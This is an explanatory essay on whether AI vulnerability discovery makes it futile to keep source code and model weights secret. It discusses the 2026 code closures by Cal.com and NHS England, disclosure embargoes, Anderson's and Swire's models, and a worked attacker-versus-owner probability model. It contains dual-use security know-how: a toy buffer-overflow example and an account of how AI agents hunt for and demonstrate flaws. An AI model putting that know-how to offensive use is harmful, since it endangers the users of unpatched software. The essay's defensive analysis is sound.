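# Does AI vulnerability discovery make it futile to keep source code and model weights secret?

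## What is kept secret, and what is secrecy supposed to prevent?

Computer security depends partly on secrets. The smallest are passwords and encryption keys, which their owners can change quickly and nobody proposes to publish. Others are larger and harder to replace. A company may keep the workings of its products private. A researcher who finds a defect in someone else's program may tell only its owner, and an AI developer may let customers use a model without letting them copy it. They all hope secrecy will make attacks harder.

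AI has put that hope in doubt. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Some organisations closed their source code that year, and critics answered that hiding it no longer protects anything. "Keeping it secret" covers several practices that guard against different things, so judging between the two sides requires defining a few terms.

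### From source code to a running program

Programmers write *source code*, which is text that people can read. A tool called a compiler translates that text into a *binary*, which contains instructions for a particular kind of processor. The compiler discards comments, and vendors usually strip out the names of variables and functions too. Most buyers of commercial software receive only the binary, whereas an open-source project publishes the source for anyone to read and compile.

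An owner can also keep the binary private and run it only on the owner's servers, as a *hosted service* such as webmail. Outsiders send requests and get replies, but the only part of the software they have a copy of is the page in their browser.

A *flaw*, or vulnerability, is a defect that lets an attacker do something the system should prevent, such as log in with the wrong password. Most bugs, like a misspelt menu, are not flaws.

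### One flaw, seen from three places

Take an invented example, a small program that greets visitors to a file server. Each visitor's computer sends two bytes giving the length of the visitor's name, and then the name itself. The programmer sets aside room for 64 characters and writes:

```
char name[64];
int n = read_length(packet);
copy(name, packet + 2, n);
```

The code lacks a length check, `if (n > 64) reject(packet);`. Two bytes can express any length up to 65,535. If an attacker announces a name of 400 characters, the program copies 400 bytes into a space of 64, and the other 336 overwrite whatever is next in memory. Often that includes the address where the program resumes after the greeting. An attacker who controls that address can sometimes redirect the program to code they choose.

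Someone with the source can spot this in seconds. The 64 is on one line, the unchecked `n` is two lines below it, and the names show what everything is for. If the programmer wrote the check in neighbouring functions, its absence here is easy to notice.

Someone with only the binary sees instructions that reserve some memory, load two bytes and call a routine, without the identifiers `name` and `packet`. Compilers often pad the space they reserve, so the 64 may have become 72. The reader has to work out that the two bytes come from a stranger's message and that the routine copies data. But all the evidence is still there, since the check is missing from the binary as well as the source. The reader can also run their own copy a million times in private and watch it crash.

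Someone probing the hosted version has much less information. Names of 10 and 64 characters work. A name of 65 probably works too, because the padding absorbs the extra byte. At 400 characters the connection drops, and the prober has to guess whether the cause is a crash, a deliberate refusal or a firewall. Every attempt also passes through the owner's machines, so the owner can log it, block the sender and perhaps find the defect first.

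Real flaws of this kind are common. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The code copied network data into a buffer with 96 bytes of room, but its only length check allowed up to 400. The flaw remained for 17 years in source code that anyone could read. The ranking of the three vantage points is less clear for flaws that are errors of logic. For example, anyone can discover that a login accepts an empty password by trying one.

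AI systems search for flaws much as a human tester would. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a sealed environment without internet access and gave Mythos Preview essentially a one-line request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, formed a hypothesis about where a flaw might lie, and ran the program to test it, repeating these steps as needed. It finished by either reporting that no flaw existed or presenting a flaw with a demonstration of it. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) call such a demonstration a proof of vulnerability, meaning an input or procedure that shows that the flaw is real. For the greeting program, a message announcing 400 characters would be enough. The Anthropic team had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold a flaw, then assigned separate copies of the model to separate files,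 starting with the most likely. A final copy filtered out trivial reports. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, another operating system, cost under $20,000. Where the team had only a binary, the model first reconstructed plausible source code from it, then searched that code and checked its ideas against the original binary.

### From discovery to an installed fix

CERT/CC, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, divides the life of a flaw into six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. This order is typical, but CERT/CC notes elsewhere that phases can recur or change places.

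In this example, a researcher finds the missing length check and reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if necessary. The vendor reproduces the crash and decides how urgent it is. A programmer adds the missing line, testers make sure that ordinary visitors can still log in, and the vendor releases a new binary with a public notice. Customers may or may not install it. The owner of a hosted service doesn't depend on customers to install the fix, because updating the servers protects every user at once.

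Until the fix exists, an attacker who learns of the flaw has a *zero-day*. (Some writers, including Anthropic, use the word for any flaw that the developers do not yet know about.) Once the fix is out, the flaw becomes a *known flaw*, or n-day, and remains dangerous on every machine without the update. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, because "the patch itself is a roadmap to the bug", as Carlini and colleagues write. Anyone can look for what changed between the old binary and the new one, find a single added comparison, and know exactly where the flaw is.

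*Flaw lifetime* runs from when a flaw enters the code until it is repaired, which took about 17 years for the FreeBSD flaw. *Repair time* starts only when the owner learns of the flaw and ends when the fix is running on the machines at risk.

Repairs can stall at any stage. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of released fixes for 629, roughly one in eight. Some of those reports were only days old, so this is not a final success rate. Users may also not have installed the released fixes. According to Lbath and colleagues, a patch for software on employees' computers in large companies can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

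### Code, flaws and weights

An owner can keep source code, knowledge of a particular flaw, or an AI model's weights secret, and each kind of secrecy denies an attacker something different.

Withholding the source code makes software harder for an attacker to analyse, and withholding the binary as well leaves them without a private copy to experiment on. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier expected attackers to concentrate on open-source software because flaws are easier to find in source code. He also expected that AI would soon be able to find them from the shipped product alone. He made an exception for custom software written for a single organisation, since an outside attacker will generally have no code to analyse. Secrecy protects only code that outsiders do not already have, so closing the source does not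 affect an *archived copy* that somebody downloaded earlier.

Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw tells the owner privately and keeps it secret for an agreed period, the *embargo*, while the owner prepares a fix. The secrecy is meant to keep attackers from learning of the flaw before it is fixed. Lbath and colleagues give 90 days as the common period and note that the practice assumes nobody else is likely to find the same flaw before the fix arrives, which is called *rediscovery*.

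Developers now disagree about how far to trust this assumption. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the embargo from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws the company reports in January 2027. Anthropic attributes the change to more frequent rediscovery as models improve. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. OpenAI, by contrast, leaves its timelines open-ended by default.

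Some details stay secret even after a flaw is fixed. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it. This secrecy is weaker than the embargo, because the patch is already public and attackers can study it. Secrecy hides little from attackers who are already using a flaw, and in that case the target for disclosure drops to seven days.

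*Model weights* are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Developers of *open-weight models* let anyone download the weights, while others offer their models only as hosted services. A developer who hosts a model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but can do none of this to a copy running on an attacker's own computers. For this reason, Schneier on Security predicts that monitoring by AI companies will matter less as people run powerful models locally. Keeping the weights secret also prevents outsiders from examining the model's internals for weaknesses.

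Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues explain that the aim was to let defenders begin securing the most important systems before models with similar abilities became broadly available.

Hiding a program's source code protects that program and its users, whereas hiding the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws protects everybody else's software. If source code leaks, its owner can still fix the flaws in it, and users have every reason to install the fixes. But if someone steals the weights, the developer cannot take back the stolen copy, and the thief has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

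### Kerckhoffs's principle and "security through obscurity"

The classic objection to secrecy dates from 1883, when the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that a cipher should work without being secret, so that an enemy who steals it gains nothing that matters. In the modern version, a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys. Its designers should assume that "the enemy knows the system", as the mathematician Claude Shannon put it, and treat everything except the keys as public knowledge.

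If a key leaks, an army can pick another, but if its cipher depends on a secret method and that method leaks, it has to devise a new one and get it to every unit. Petitcolas generalizes from this that any secret is a potential source of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, pointed out that Kerckhoffs's principle requires security to be independent of secrecy but doesn't require publication. He considered publishing a design worthwhile when people are able and willing to examine it and others on the same side can learn from it. Cryptography meets both conditions. He thought missile guidance fails the second, since few friends would gain from the algorithms and some enemies would.

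Kerckhoffs's principle does not imply that secrecy never delays an attacker. It also fits ordinary software badly. A cryptographer can put everything that must stay secret into one key, but a large program contains undiscovered flaws, and its safety depends partly on their staying undiscovered. The owner cannot replace these secrets as one would replace a key, because the owner does not know what they are.

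Eugene Spafford, who helped popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity" around 1990, later complained that people misuse it. In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, he argues that hiding code does provide some security, because it makes attackers work harder and forces them into probing that a defender may notice. He objects to relying on a hidden design or hidden flaws as the main protection, which is what the phrase properly describes, and above all to trying to keep a known flaw secret indefinitely. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, argue more strongly against hiding known flaws, warning that in extreme cases attackers know of a problem long before most defenders do. Their example is a weakness in the internet's domain name system, where they think secrecy probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection.

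British government guidance combines the two ideas. Under *Making source code open and reusable*, last updated in 2017, departments must publish new source code, including most code that enforces security, and must store keys separately. They may keep some code closed, such as code that protects against fraud. According to the guidance, publishing the exact versions of software in use can also help attackers spot what is out of date.

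In a comment under the CERIAS post, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave another reason to prefer keys. One can calculate the odds that an attacker will guess a random key, but not the odds that they will guess a secret design. The same is true of hidden source code, so estimates of its value have to rely on evidence about what attackers manage to do without it.

### What "futile" means

"Secrecy doesn't work" can mean that secrecy isn't enough on its own, and Spafford and almost anyone who has run a server would agree with that. Calling secrecy *futile* is a much stronger claim, that it adds no useful delay or protection.

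A delay is useful if the defender can use it, mostly by installing a fix before an attack comes. Suppose hiding the greeting program's source delays attackers by a week. The owner of a hosted version may find and fix the missing check in that time if they are looking for flaws themselves. If the same code runs in a door lock that nobody can update, the week only postpones the break-in.

The claim also needs separate evidence for each kind of secret. Hiding source code would be futile if attackers found flaws about as quickly without it. The *source advantage*, which is how many times faster they work with the source than without it, would then be close to one. An embargo would be futile if other people reliably found the same flaw before the fix was ready. Withholding weights would be futile if an equally capable model were already free to download. Even when secrecy isn't futile, it may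 not be worthwhile. For example, a company that hides its code loses flaw reports from outsiders who would have read it.

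## Why did some organisations close their code in 2026, and what did their critics answer?

Cal.com, which makes calendar-booking software, announced on 14 April 2026 that it was making the code behind its commercial service private after five years of developing it in public. Two weeks later NHS England, which runs the public health service in England, told its staff to hide nearly all the code they had published. Both organisations gave AI as the reason, and had in mind the kind of flaw-finding that Mythos Preview had just demonstrated. The government's own digital specialists, another software company and several open-source campaigners told them they were making a mistake.

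### Cal.com and Discourse

Cal.com's co-founder Bailey Pumfleet (2026), in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, gave security as the only reason for the change. He argued that breaking into an application used to take an experienced, skilled attacker a lot of time, and that people don't have the patience to find every flaw. Now, he wrote, anyone can point an AI system at public code and have it search all of it methodically. He compared publishing code to giving attackers the blueprints of a vault, and cited a 27-year-old flaw that AI had recently found in a BSD operating system.

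The example is awkward for both sides. The flaw survived for 27 years in public code, which counts against the idea that outside readers can be relied on to find flaws. But Anthropic's researchers found it, and they were looking on the defenders' behalf.

Pumfleet also complained that the AI security scanners now sold by several start-ups each reported different flaws, so Cal.com could not treat any one list as complete. A company can fix everything its scanner reports and still not know what an attacker's scanner would find. Pumfleet called closing the code an imperfect solution and hoped to reverse it one day.

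Cal.com still released an open version, Cal.diy, which anyone may reuse. According to daily.dev's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*, it lacks features that companies need, such as team accounts and corporate single sign-on, and Cal.com recommends it only for personal use. Pumfleet wrote that the production code had become very different from this version, with major rewrites of the parts that log users in and handle their data. An archived copy of the old public code is therefore an imperfect guide to the running service, including parts that an attacker would particularly want to read.

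Discourse makes forum software that more than 22,000 communities use, and it has published its code since 2013. One of its founders replied to Cal.com in a post titled *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source*. Discourse's team had spent months using models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix flaws. The company agreed with Cal.com that AI had made finding flaws far faster, but disagreed about who benefits.

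Discourse put the cost of scanning its entire codebase at about $2,000 at list prices, or about $50 on a $200-a-month subscription. The year before, it had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security scans that it now considers much worse. These prices support Pumfleet's argument as much as Discourse's, because an attacker can buy the same subscription and run the same scan on any public code.

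Discourse answered that attackers don't need the source. A web application sends much of itself to the user's browser, including the page's code, the format of its requests and the checks on what a user types. AI makes all of this easier to study. Discourse added that AI systems can also work on binaries, though outsiders don't have the binaries for a hosted service like Cal.com's. It conceded that closing the repository may hide some details of what runs on the server. Those details can be important. For instance, an outsider can't see in the browser whether the server checks that a user is allowed to open a particular calendar, and has to find out by trying.

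Discourse described how it uses AI to scan its own code. The system goes through hundreds of controllers, the parts of the program that each handle one kind of request, and looks for flaws in each separately. For every suspected flaw, an AI agent must write a test that demonstrates the problem in a complete working copy of Discourse. Only suspected flaws that pass this step reach a human, usually with a draft fix attached. The most recent monthly release contained fixes for 50 security issues from these scans.

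A company could run the same scans on a private repository, so the 50 fixes are evidence for scanning, not for openness. Part of Discourse's case for openness was that a team looks for flaws earlier and harder when it knows strangers are reading its code, while a team that hides its code may assume nobody can look.

Discourse also wrote that hundreds of outside developers had contributed security patches over the years, though it did not say how many recent fixes came from outsiders. It argued that researchers in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws, do better work when they can read the source. It had nonetheless paused the cash rewards, because AI had made reports so plentiful that it was hard to judge fairly who deserved a reward. Discourse also said that in 13 years it had seen no evidence that open code made it less secure, but scanning the code for $50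 was not possible for nearly all of that time.

Discourse did not accuse Cal.com of bad faith, but suspected that security was "a convenient frame" for a business decision. It noted that rivals can copy open code and sell a hosted version at half the price, that contributors object to decisions, and that investors ask why a company gives its product away. It offered no evidence about Cal.com in particular, and Pumfleet has given security as the only reason. Even if Cal.com had a commercial motive, that would not show that closing the code fails to improve security.

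### NHS England

NHS England issued guidance note SDLC-8 on 29 April 2026. It made every repository (the online store of a project's code and its history) private by default from 11 May, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). Teams that wanted an exemption had to declare it by 6 May and show an "explicit and exceptional need" to an internal engineering board.

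NHS England was concerned that public repositories reveal design decisions, configuration details and other context as well as flaws in the code. It wrote that AI models such as Mythos can now take in and reason about this material on a large scale. A spokesperson described the restriction as temporary, while the organisation assessed the effect of the new models.

According to a report in the trade journal HSJ, summarised by the patient-safety website pslhub (2026), researchers with access to Mythos prompted the note by telling NHS England that the model could find flaws in open-source software used across the health service. One of the researchers, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, runs the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that works on threats to open-source software. He warned that attacks on these flaws could seriously affect services the public uses, but said that restricting access to the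 code "will not improve security".

Harbuz added that the flaws were not unique to the NHS. If they were in shared components that thousands of organisations use, NHS England cannot hide them by closing its own repositories, because the components stay public elsewhere. It can at most hide which components and versions its services depend on. That has some value, since British officials had already accepted in 2017 that this information is useful to attackers. If the flaws were in code that NHS England's own staff wrote, closure hides much more. The press accounts are consistent with both possibilities.

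Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's old digital unit, published the plan on his blog, shkspr.mobi, after several people leaked it to him. He argued that most of the repositories held data sets, guidance, research tools and page designs that could not realistically lead to a security incident. He recalled that NHSX had released the code of its Covid contact-tracing app as soon as the public could install it, and that this caused no incident. That was a single app, released well before AI scanning became cheap. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) statement *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) added that attackers could still analyse the running systems. Eden and FSFE both pointed out that other people already had copies of the code, which Eden had helped to ensure.

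NHS England had some defenders. Saif Abed, a founding partner of the cyber security consultancy AbedGraham, told Digital Health News that closing the code was a sensible temporary step. He expected it to lead to a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it.

Mythos may not be the whole explanation either. NHS England removed its open-source policy pages in December 2025, months before Anthropic announced the model, and called this a routine clean-up. In Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*, a source working with the organisation instead cited security concerns and a belief that it lacked the staff to maintain open-source software. If it did lack the staff, closing the repositories did not fix the shortage.

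Estimates differ on how many repositories NHS England closed. The Register reported the plan in *NHS to close-source hundreds of GitHub repos over AI, security concerns* (2026). Eden's *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* put the number closed by 17 May at nearly 200, while other estimates for the same date ran to more than 850.

Part of the difference probably comes from what people count. The *NHS England* page of a public tracker of government code listed 1,287 repositories across nine accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and classed only 371 of them as active. Someone who counts only maintained projects will get a much smaller number than someone who includes abandoned prototypes.

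### The Government Digital Service guidance

On 14 May, three days after NHS England's deadline, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for the British government's online services, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026) with the science and technology department. It did not name NHS England. Its main instruction was to keep publishing code by default.

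GDS accepted that publishing source code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis", that AI may increase this effect, and that the effect is strongest where maintenance is weak and fixes are slow. But it judged that this advantage usually matters little compared with whether a weakness exists and how quickly the owner removes it. It based this judgement on "user research" and did not quantify "modestly".

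The guidance sets a minimum standard for publishing code, which GDS presented as what older rules already assumed. Each repository needs a named owner, a plan for how long someone will maintain it, and a monitored address where outsiders can report flaws. The code must contain no passwords or keys, and no operational details, such as internal network addresses, that would make an attack materially easier. Teams must use automatic tools that update outside components and scan for flaws and stray passwords. They must also agree deadlines for repairing serious flaws and be able to show that they meet them. If nobody maintains a repository, the team must label and archive it, and any service that still runs on the code must have an owner or shut down.

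A team that falls short of the standard must find the staff or retire the system, and may not close its code instead. Only teams that already meet the standard can ask for an exception, and they must write a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what that attacker would gain from publication and how that would realistically lead to harm. GDS wanted these exceptions to be narrow and to expire unless reapproved.

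GDS says open code helps attackers most when its owner is slow to repair it, yet slow owners are the ones it does not allow to close their code. A few months of secrecy might help a badly maintained service more than a well-run one. GDS replied that owners would not spend those months on repairs. It warned that private repositories create a false sense of security and reduce the urgency of fixing anything, and that closure tends to become permanent because making the code fit to publish again takes more and more work. It also feared that other departments would copy a broad "AI" justification. GDS supported these claims about how organisations behave with reasoning rather than examples.

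In September, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published an assessment of the episode, *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026), which sided firmly with GDS. Kimmich and John objected that NHS England had held no public consultation, published no threat model and offered no evidence that closure took any meaningful advantage away from attackers. Their complaint about the process is fair, but it does not show that closure took no advantage away from attackers, and GDS had just said that it took some.

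Their most interesting argument was that a closure justified by what one restricted model can do would soon be outdated, because anyone would be able to download a comparable model. They cited the UK AI Security Institute's finding in July that open-weight models were matching the hacking ability of leading closed models from four or five months earlier. But this argument could equally persuade an anxious manager to keep the code closed, since it means that the number of capable attackers will grow.

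Kimmich and John were less sure that government bodies would keep to the GDS policy. The NHS already had open-source policies, and managers abandoned them as soon as they heard an alarming briefing. GDS standards apply across government, but enforcement is patchy. They pointed to the United States, where federal agencies for a few years required software suppliers to sign statements about their security practices, until the government rescinded the requirement in January 2026. They concluded that rules last longer when they rely on evidence that others can observe, preferably in machine-readable form, than when they rely on signed paperwork.

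### What happened next

Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, reported for FSFE on 23 November no sign that NHS England would reverse its "temporary" measure, which was by then more than six months old. Across four NHS-related organisations, at least 152 more repositories had disappeared from their public locations since the start of September, and about a third of the organisations' repositories had gone since May. The missing repositories included code for vaccination and screening services and for producing health statistics. FSFE campaigns for open code, and some of the 152 repositories may have been moved or renamed for reasons unrelated to security.

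Other parts of government were opening their code. In September Kat Stevens (2026) described in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source* how the housing ministry had just published the code of a system it uses to manage Homes for Ukraine data. She admitted that showing one's mistakes was daunting.

Two months later, a security researcher produced findings that both sides could cite. Kobie (2026) reported in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the firm ControlPlane had used Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet models to examine 349 public codebases belonging to 33 British public bodies, and had found problems in two-thirds of them. In one case the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working Microsoft login credential in a repository for 18 months. The credential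 gave access to all of the organisation's SharePoint document sites.

Anyone with a subscription could have found that credential, which is what NHS England feared. Closing the repository would have hidden it from newcomers, but the credential would still have worked for anyone who had already copied it. The fix was to cancel it and issue a new one. The GDS standard forbids storing credentials in any repository, public or private. The finding also suggests that many teams were publishing code without meeting the minimum standard, so "open by default" was often riskier in practice than it was on paper.

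### Where the sides disagree about facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether the public should be able to read software it has paid for. Much of the rest depends on four factual questions.

- Do separate searchers find the same flaws? Discourse counts on its scans catching the kind of flaw that an attacker's AI would find, so that it can patch first. Pumfleet saw scanners that each reported something different. If he is right, an owner cannot scan its way to safety, though outside reviewers would also be more useful, because they would find what the owner had missed.
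- How much harder is the search without source code? Discourse and Eden think AI has made the difference small, and GDS called it modest. Cal.com's decision makes sense only if it is large for a hosted service.
- What is an old copy worth? Critics of NHS England say that closing code after publication is pointless because others have already saved it. That depends on how much of the old code is still running, and on how many of its flaws are still there.
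- How fast do owners make repairs? Discourse says it can patch every forum it hosts within hours. GDS thinks speed of repair matters more than whether the code is visible, while Cal.com and NHS England both acted as though they needed more time.

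## When does hiding code help the defender in principle?

In 2002, long before anyone could scan a codebase for $50, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that open and closed systems are equally secure under ideal conditions. The claim caused some consternation, and he restated it more carefully in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, where he stressed the words "in an ideal world".

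### Anderson's equivalence argument

Anderson started from how software improves under testing. A bug that causes a failure every ten minutes or so will probably turn up in the first ten minutes, while one that causes a failure every million hours will probably survive testing. Testing therefore removes the easy bugs first, and the rest get steadily harder to find. For a large program, the combined effect is that after t hours of testing, the chance that the next test produces a failure is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. A program that runs for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs about 10,000 hours of testing. Anderson applied the same rule to security flaws, treating an attack as the next test.

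Now suppose hiding the source makes flaws λ times harder to find. Anderson cited an estimate of 3 to 5 for this λ, the source advantage, in mature systems. If the testers had the source and only the attackers lack it, an attack succeeds with probability K/(λt), so hiding the code divides the risk by λ. But if the testers also had to work without the source, their t hours achieved only as much as t/λ hours would have with it. The two λs then cancel and the risk is K/t again, because the attacker searches more slowly but the testers have left more easy flaws to find.

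The result depends on who does the testing. Anderson argued that although dozens of employees may test a product for months with the source, tens of thousands of customers then test the beta version without it, and their effort far outweighs the employees' even if λ is as large as 100. That was a fair description of commercial software in 2002, but it fits less well now that Discourse can scan its entire codebase for $2,000 or less. If most of the effective testing happens inside the company, with the source, then Anderson's formula puts a closed product nearer to K/λt, and hiding the code helps. An open project can still be more secure, but only if outsiders scan it a great deal and report what they find.

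Anderson assumed that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent and similarly distributed, that testers discover them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. He didn't think real software met these conditions. He compared his result to a theorem that any well-behaved auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. In practice, governments that sold mobile phone spectrum under slightly different rules raised very different sums. Auction designers can still use the theorem to identify which conditions to worry about.

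Several of the exceptions Anderson discussed favour closed code. K/t holds only in the long run. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anyone can search the Linux source for places where it applies, but finding out whether it works on Windows takes much more effort, so Microsoft gains some time. Source code also shows attackers which parts are new, and experienced testers know that new code has the most bugs. Anderson also doubted that volunteers would give a dull component, such as smartcard reader software, as much attention as a hostile government might.

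Other departures favour openness. Programmers who expect strangers to read their work may write it more carefully, which lowers K. Vendors also tend to waste the time secrecy gives them. One vendor spent an entire nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame for the flaw.

Anderson's example of secrecy that failed suddenly was the cryptographic processor that protects cash machine PINs. Banks had used these devices for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed quickly, and the technology was soon largely ineffective. Obscurity had protected the devices for years, but it had also left many related flaws for the first outsiders who looked.

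Anderson wanted somebody to study a program that had split into an open and a closed version. Cal.com (closed) and Cal.diy (open) are now such a pair, although Cal.com has rewritten so much of the production code that comparing them would be messy.

### Swire's first-time attacks

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, wanted to know why computer experts say there is no security through obscurity while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his answer, a two-by-two matrix of how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

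| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The hard cases are in the information-sharing corner, where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot. Software flaws are often there, since a published patch also helps attackers find the flaw.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why hiding a defense often works less well for computers than for military bases. The pit works well against the first intruder but badly against the tenth, especially if the first nine have told their friends where it is. Hiding something therefore helps less as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each one and share more of what they learn. All three conditions apply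 to packaged software, since a hacker can crash copy after copy at home, learn from each crash and post the results online.

Dave Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, replied to Swire on the Full Disclosure mailing list that the comparison with physical attacks was worthless. He said that researchers normally control the program they are studying completely and can rerun it from any state they like, so they don't "attack" it in the military sense. He conceded that web applications are one of the few exceptions, because the researcher has to work on somebody else's machine. Swire had also mentioned software running on a system to which the attacker has no continuous access. Although they disagreed about the comparison, both men distinguished binaries that people can run on their own machines from hosted services.

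Swire concluded that disclosure helps most when a program has many users, the owner can't tell them about a flaw without also tipping off attackers, and nobody can order them to install a fix. A hosted service differs because one company runs it and can patch it alone. By this reasoning, the case for secrecy is stronger for Cal.com's production service than for the components that NHS England shares with thousands of other organisations.

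AI weakens part of Swire's argument for secrecy. Security experts told him that news of an attack spread more slowly among hackers than people assumed, because many hackers followed scripts they did not understand and got stuck when a step failed. AI can help them past that step, and Schneier on Security argues that automated exploitation gives unsophisticated attackers abilities far beyond their understanding.

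### A race for one flaw

Swire's matrix uses only "high" and "low" ratings, which is why Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called it semi-mathematical. Anderson's formula uses numbers but assumes instant repair. A simple model of a race between an attacker and an owner can include both the source advantage and repair time. The rates in the race below are invented to show how the quantities interact.

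A program ships with one flaw. An attacker finds it at a constant rate of a per year, so if a = 0.1, the search takes ten years on average. The owner, searching independently, finds it at rate d. After the owner finds it, it takes R years to get the fix running on the machines at risk. P is the chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the fix is running.

It is easier to calculate the chance that the owner stays safe, which requires two things to happen:

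- The owner finds the flaw before the attacker does. The two of them together find it at rate a + d, and the owner's share of that is d/(a+d).
- The attacker then fails to find it for the whole of the repair time. At a constant rate a, the chance of finding nothing in R years is e^(−aR). The attacker's earlier failures don't change this, because a search at a constant rate has no memory.

Multiplying the two gives the chance of safety, and subtracting that from 1 gives

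P = 1 − [d/(a+d)] · e^(−aR)

If repair is instant, R is zero and the formula reduces to a/(a+d), the attacker's share of the combined search. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses this expression for the chance that an attacker compromises an AI system.

Suppose the owner would take five years on average to find the flaw (d = 0.2) and three months to repair it (R = 0.25). An attacker would take ten years on average with the source (a = 0.1) and fifty without it (a = 0.02), so the source advantage is five, the top of the range Anderson cited. With open code, the chance of safety is 0.667 × 0.975, or 0.65, so P is about 35%. With closed code, it is 0.909 × 0.995, or 0.905, so P is about 10%. Nearly all the risk comes from the attacker finding the flaw first, since the three months of repair add less than two percentage points even when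 the code is open.

### What happens when both sides speed up

Now give both sides AI that searches 20, 200 or 2,000 times faster.

| Search speed, both sides | Repair time | P, open code | P, closed code | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3 months | 35% | 10% | 25 |
| 20× | 3 months | 60% | 18% | 42 |
| 200× | 3 months | 99.6% | 67% | 33 |
| 2,000× | 3 months | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0 |
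| 200× | 4½ days | 48% | 13.5% | 35 |

If the owner's rate of finding the flaw, d, and the attacker's rate, a, grow by the same factor, the owner's chance of finding it first, d/(a+d), doesn't change. The danger is that an attacker finds the flaw while the owner is still repairing it. At 200 times the old speed, a three-month repair gives the attacker time for as much searching as 50 years did before. In that time, an attacker with the source would expect to find the flaw five times over. One without the source would expect to find it about once, which still leaves a fair chance of missing it.

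So as search gets faster, secrecy first becomes more valuable and then loses its value. With these numbers, hiding the code lowers P the most at a speed-up of about 65, from 87% to 34%. Past that point the benefit shrinks, and beyond a speed-up of about 120 even an attacker without the code is more likely than not to find the flaw before the repair is finished.

Faster repair makes hiding code valuable again. In the last row, the owner makes repairs 20 times faster, in four and a half days, and P falls to 48% with open code and 13.5% with closed. To return to the original 35% and 10%, the owner would have to make repairs 200 times faster, in about 11 hours. A hosted service might manage that, but a door lock maker would not.

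If AI removes the advantage attackers get from having the source code, as Discourse thinks it nearly has, then a and P are the same whether the code is open or hidden, so hiding it doesn't help the defender.

Secrecy also loses its value if openness brings in enough outside help. Suppose that outsiders who read the code raise the owner's discovery rate fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, just as access to the source raises the attacker's from 0.02 to 0.1. With instant repair, the two effects cancel exactly, and P is about 9% whether the program is open or closed. This is a simple case of Anderson's equivalence. If repair takes three months, the effects still nearly cancel at the old speeds, with P at 11% for the open program and 10% for the closed one. But if both sides find flaws 200 times faster, P is 99% for the open program and 67% for the closed one, because outsiders help find the flaw but don't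 shorten the repair.

Even if outside readers reported every flaw the day it shipped, an attacker with the source would still have three months to find it before it was repaired. Once both sides search about five times faster than in the original example, that window alone puts an open program at more risk than a closed one. The argument for open code therefore depends on fast repairs as well as many readers. This supports the Government Digital Service's insistence on repair deadlines more than its claim that the source gives attackers only a modest advantage.

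### Testing the assumptions

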